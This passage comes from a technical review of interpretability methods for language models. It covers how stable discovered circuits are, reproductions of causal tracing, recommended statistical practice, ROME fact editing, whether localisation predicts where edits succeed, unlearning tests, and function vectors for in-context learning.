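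Differences in the circuits probably explain much of this. In the four larger Pythia models, every ACDC circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size, the average accuracy in those models was 15% or less. Méloux and colleagues also mainly used EAP-IG, and their circuits were often much smaller.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the five Pythia models reaches 0.8 even within a band, although their circuits work on each other's data. The one-edge circuit in GPT-2 small passes easily. An overlap score therefore helps in deciding how much to trust a list of edges, but it does not show whether two circuits perform the same function.

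*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) provides evidence against a single mechanism. It varied choices such as the search objective, corruption, metric and circuit size on one task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits overlapped more than random ones of the same size, but their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

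This seems to contradict the Pythia study, in which pairs of circuits from the larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The transfer and patching tests are better evidence that the Pythia models share a mechanism. The study mostly kept its method fixed, so it leaves open whether different analytic choices would find different mechanisms.

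### Reproducing causal tracing

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the average traces of Meng and colleagues in GPT-2 XL with the same settings. They found the same main pattern, with MLP effects at the subject's last token and attention effects at the end of the prompt. The MLPs also had a weaker but visible effect at the end of the prompt, so the roles of MLPs and attention were less clearly separated than Meng and colleagues had implied.

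Individual facts varied more. Niu and colleagues point to an example in the original paper where the MLPs matter at both sites. They conclude that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues conjectured.

They also traced two kinds of grammatical agreement. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books"), the early MLP site and late attention site did not persist. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect at around layer 25. These results limit how far the pattern extends but do not contradict a claim about factual recall.

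### Averages over mixed prompts

An average can be precise and still describe none of the prompts. Suppose a dataset contains 50 prompts of type 1 and 50 of type 2, and the model uses a different head for each:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on type 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on type 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average effect | 1 | 1 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The two heads don't contribute equally on any prompt, although the averages suggest that they do on every prompt. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would only narrow the intervals around 1. If type 2 made up 5% of the data, head B's average would be 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 would remove it from the circuit even though those prompts depend on it. A plot of the individual effects would show the two groups.

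The IOI task contains such a mixture, since the right name comes first in some sentences ("Mary and John … John") and the repeated name comes first in others ("John and Mary … John"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly, and the circuits split cleanly into these two groups. The method follows signals through attention without patching, so the split still needs a causal test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also found distinct circuits for different templates and recommends searching each template separately.

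Differences between groups can also matter for performance. Gemma-2-2B's addition circuits differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and reversing the order could change its accuracy by more than 20%.

Pooling results from different models creates a similar problem. Across the five Pythia models, circuits that kept a larger fraction of the model's edges also had a larger share of edges common to all conditions (correlation 0.96). Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01.

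### Statistical practice

1. Fix the metric and threshold in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose each model's threshold on the control condition and used it unchanged for every band. They also checked the neighbouring thresholds, which changed circuit size two- to threefold but hardly affected transfer between bands. A rule that flags heads two standard deviations from the average head needs particular care, because it would flag six or seven of 144 heads if all the effects were normally distributed noise.
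2. Keep some prompts for the final test. The Pythia study used 70% of its examples to find circuits, 15% to choose the threshold and 15% to test the result. Components that reach the shortlist partly by luck will tend to score lower on new prompts. To support a claim about new wordings, the test set should contain templates that the search never used.
3. Calculate confidence intervals over independent units. Ten noise draws on one prompt are not ten prompts, so average them first. If 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates, resampling whole templates gives a more honest interval for a claim about other templates. Testing 144 heads at the 5% level will also produce about seven false positives if none has an effect, so the analysis should correct for the number of tests.
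4. Run a control. A copy of the model with random weights shows how large an effect the method finds without any training, as in the study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues. For a circuit, compare its score with those of random sets of the same size. All 75 Pythia circuits beat 100 random sets of edges, but this is a fairly easy test because random edges may not form a working route from input to output. Random components from the same layers would be a harder one.
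5. Repeat the whole search and report the overlap alongside its chance level. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction f of the edges have an expected Jaccard index of about f/(2 − f). This is 0.18 for Pythia-70M, whose circuits kept 31% of the edges, but only 0.014 for Pythia-1.4B, whose circuits kept 2.8%. The larger model's lower overlap is therefore much further above chance in relative terms. Each circuit should also be run on the other samples' test prompts.
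6. Report how often each component was selected. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if its probability of selection passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. On 100 classes of images, circuits from 40 random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973. Those repetitions changed the seed, so the figure is not comparable with overlap between bootstrap samples of prompts.

How many repetitions are practical depends on the method. Extracting the 75 Pythia circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, and the researchers recommend at least five datasets per condition for models with a billion parameters or more. A hundred bootstrap searches are more realistic with gradient methods, or when the exact effects for each prompt are already saved, because resampling them requires no further model runs.

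## Does locating a component tell you where to edit?

Suppose restoring the MLP outputs at the end of "The Space Needle" brings back the answer "Seattle". This result alone doesn't establish that the weights of those MLPs store the fact, or that someone who wants to change the fact should edit those weights, so Meng and colleagues went on to edit them.

### ROME: rewriting one fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of activations inside the MLP at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector the MLP then adds to the residual stream. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value that belongs to one subject:

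1. Place 50 short random texts before the subject and average the key over them. This gives k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an MLP output v\* that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris", while hardly changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero if k and k\* have little in common.

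The first test was zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), with 10,000 facts edited in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the model's accuracy on the edited statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 21.3% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.6% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 92.3% | 47.2% | 23.4% |
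| ROME | 99.8% | 88.1% | 24.2% |

ROME beat ordinary fine-tuning by six points on paraphrases and by very little elsewhere. Meng and colleagues note that the unrelated facts are a poor check for damage, since an edit is most likely to spill over to similar subjects. They built a harder dataset, CounterFact, which includes prompts about these neighbouring subjects. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL still gave the right answer the higher probability on 40.4% of the neighbour prompts, compared with 75.4% after ROME and 78.1% before any edit.

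These scores show that ROME works, but the apparent support for tracing came from testing edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to the MLP peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate picture of where and how the model stores facts.

But the sweep compares averages over many facts. If middle layers are good places to edit any fact, the two averages would peak at the same layers even if tracing a particular fact did not help predict where to edit it. A sharper test is whether a fact with a strong tracing effect at a given layer is also easier to edit there.

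### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran this test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers and took the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28, one layer at a time. With p for the probability of the false answer, their measure of success was

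rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Edits at layer 6 still had an average rewrite score of 99%. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero for most other layers.

A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

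Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They ran each version with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from tracing with any of the four methods.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing, in percentage points |
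|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the right answer although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Fact forcing was the only task with a noticeable relationship. It has little practical use, but it is the task most like a restored run. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, zsRE, a different localisation method that sets activations to zero, and the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

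The two studies are compatible. Meng and colleagues used average traces to find a range of layers where editing works well, but tracing an individual fact barely helps further in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average.

### Carrying a fact without storing it

The simplest explanation is that tracing finds activations that carry information, and that information need not be stored in the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) used the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a matching prompt with "Rocky". It reports that the answer depended on the state at the stated name, which the model read in late layers, and that the state at "dog" in the question held no copy. The experiment covered only seven facts, but the dog's name came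 from the prompt and not from the weights, so a strong patching effect is not by itself evidence that the weights store a fact.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, give a more general reason. A patch overwrites everything that has flowed into an activation, so patching cannot show whether a component extracts a fact or passes it along. They swapped weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens only.

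Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none of it. In some cases one of the two places was enough. The models could therefore attach the fact to the name as they processed it, or retrieve it just before answering, partly in the MLPs of the final layers. An edit that blocks one route could leave the other working.

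The method tests weights, though it needs two versions of the same model, and facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored differently from those learned in pretraining. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) takes a similar approach to removing people's identities from models that process images and text, combining causal tracing with weight transplantation. It reports that the MLP layers chosen this way matter for selectively removing an identity.

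### Overriding a fact from another layer

Tracing might identify the storage site correctly and still be a poor guide to editing. Suppose a few middle layers raise the logit of "Seattle" by 4, and the logits of "Seattle" and "Paris" would otherwise be equal. An edit in any other layer that raises the logit of "Paris" by 6 changes the answer to "Paris", even though the weights that produce "Seattle" are untouched.

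Hase and colleagues favour this explanation. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so editing a single layer can apparently outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. They also find it surprising that the location of an edit matters so little, because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones and swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

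Overriding would also explain the result for fact erasure, where knowing the storage site should help most. The erasure score measures only the probability of the right answer, and editing another layer can lower that probability without removing the stored fact.

### Does the old fact remain?

Perhaps the editing test was too easy. If nearly every layer scores above 96%, there is little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes mostly from the failure of edits at layer 28.

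This objection is partly right, but the tracing effect still does little to predict how well an edit works. Scores on paraphrases varied much more, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance for ROME. Adding the tracing effect raised that to 30.3%.

A more serious weakness is that a high rewrite score does not show that the old fact is gone. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits work in one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle. Unlearning aims to remove private or dangerous information, so it fails if the fact remains in the model, even if the rewrite score does not detect it.

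*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the storage site is known. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used several methods to make the models unlearn half of the groups, and scored how well each method's changes singled out the weights that stored those details. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

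On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, made the model forget almost as well as a method that was given the true weights. SimNPO's localisation score was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the other method. The location of the edit therefore made little difference to the outputs, as the override explanation predicts.

The difference appeared in a harder test, in which Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them repeatedly for the deleted ones. Both models leaked the fewest email addresses when the informed method had been used, but SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences equally well.

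This is the best evidence that location matters for editing, but it concerns true storage sites rather than traced ones, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing. One of their methods, AlphaEdit, edits early and middle layers because of earlier tracing work. It produced the least forgetting and was highly susceptible to the attack. The test also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it can change only certain MLP matrices and the stored details were scattered over individual weights throughout most of the network. Ordinary training may not confine a fact to any small set of weights.

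Other studies find practical benefits from localisation, depending on how it is done:

- Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that edits lasted better when they changed the MLPs that look up facts than when they changed components chosen for their effect on the output.
- *CLUE* (2025) compared five unlearning methods that localise first with three that fine-tune, and the localising methods preserved more of the models' other abilities. They may do so simply because they change fewer weights.
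- *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Forgetting did less collateral damage in models whose representations overlapped less, so the site is not the only thing that matters.
- *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that circuits shift during further training, so a map made beforehand can go out of date. This affects skills that rely on attention more than knowledge in MLPs.

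The three explanations can all be true. A trace is best used to list candidate places to edit, as *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localisation as one input to the decision. Edits to those candidates should then be compared with edits to a fixed middle layer and to random weights, using paraphrases, related facts and attempts to recover the old answer.

### Function vectors

Some uses of mediation analysis need no claim about storage. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", it should continue with "bad". They looked for attention heads that carry the information about which task to perform:

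1. For each task, run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. This is the corrupted prompt.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure the gain in the probability of the right answer.
4. Average the gain over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest average indirect effect. In GPT-J, the researchers chose 10 of 448.
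5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. It includes only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

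| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added GPT-J's average residual stream state from the correct prompts, accuracy without examples was 9.5%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

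The vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with vectors built to promote the same 100 top words, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. They could also combine some vectors. Adding the vector for "give the capital of the first item" to the vector for "copy the last item in a list", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", gave the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% from ten examples. The same arithmetic reached only 6% for French translation, compared with 45% from examples.

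This experiment avoids the problem with ROME because it directly tests what patching suggests. Patching suggests that the heads' outputs carry the task, and the experiment adds those outputs to another prompt. The test doesn't depend on where the weights that store the antonym of "good" are. Success still doesn't show that the model relies on these heads when it learns from examples in the normal way.

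In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the effect of removing attention heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They scored the heads on 26 tasks, removed the top function-vector or induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning, but in models with over a billion parameters, removing them while keeping the top function-vector heads did little more harm than removing random heads. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

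The two kinds of head are still related. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the metric. Earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters.

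It may be possible to find the heads without patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects them by how far their outputs on a task deviate from what an average model of attention predicts, and uses the deviations as function vectors. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no corrupted prompts, but showing that the vector has an effect still requires adding it to a new prompt.
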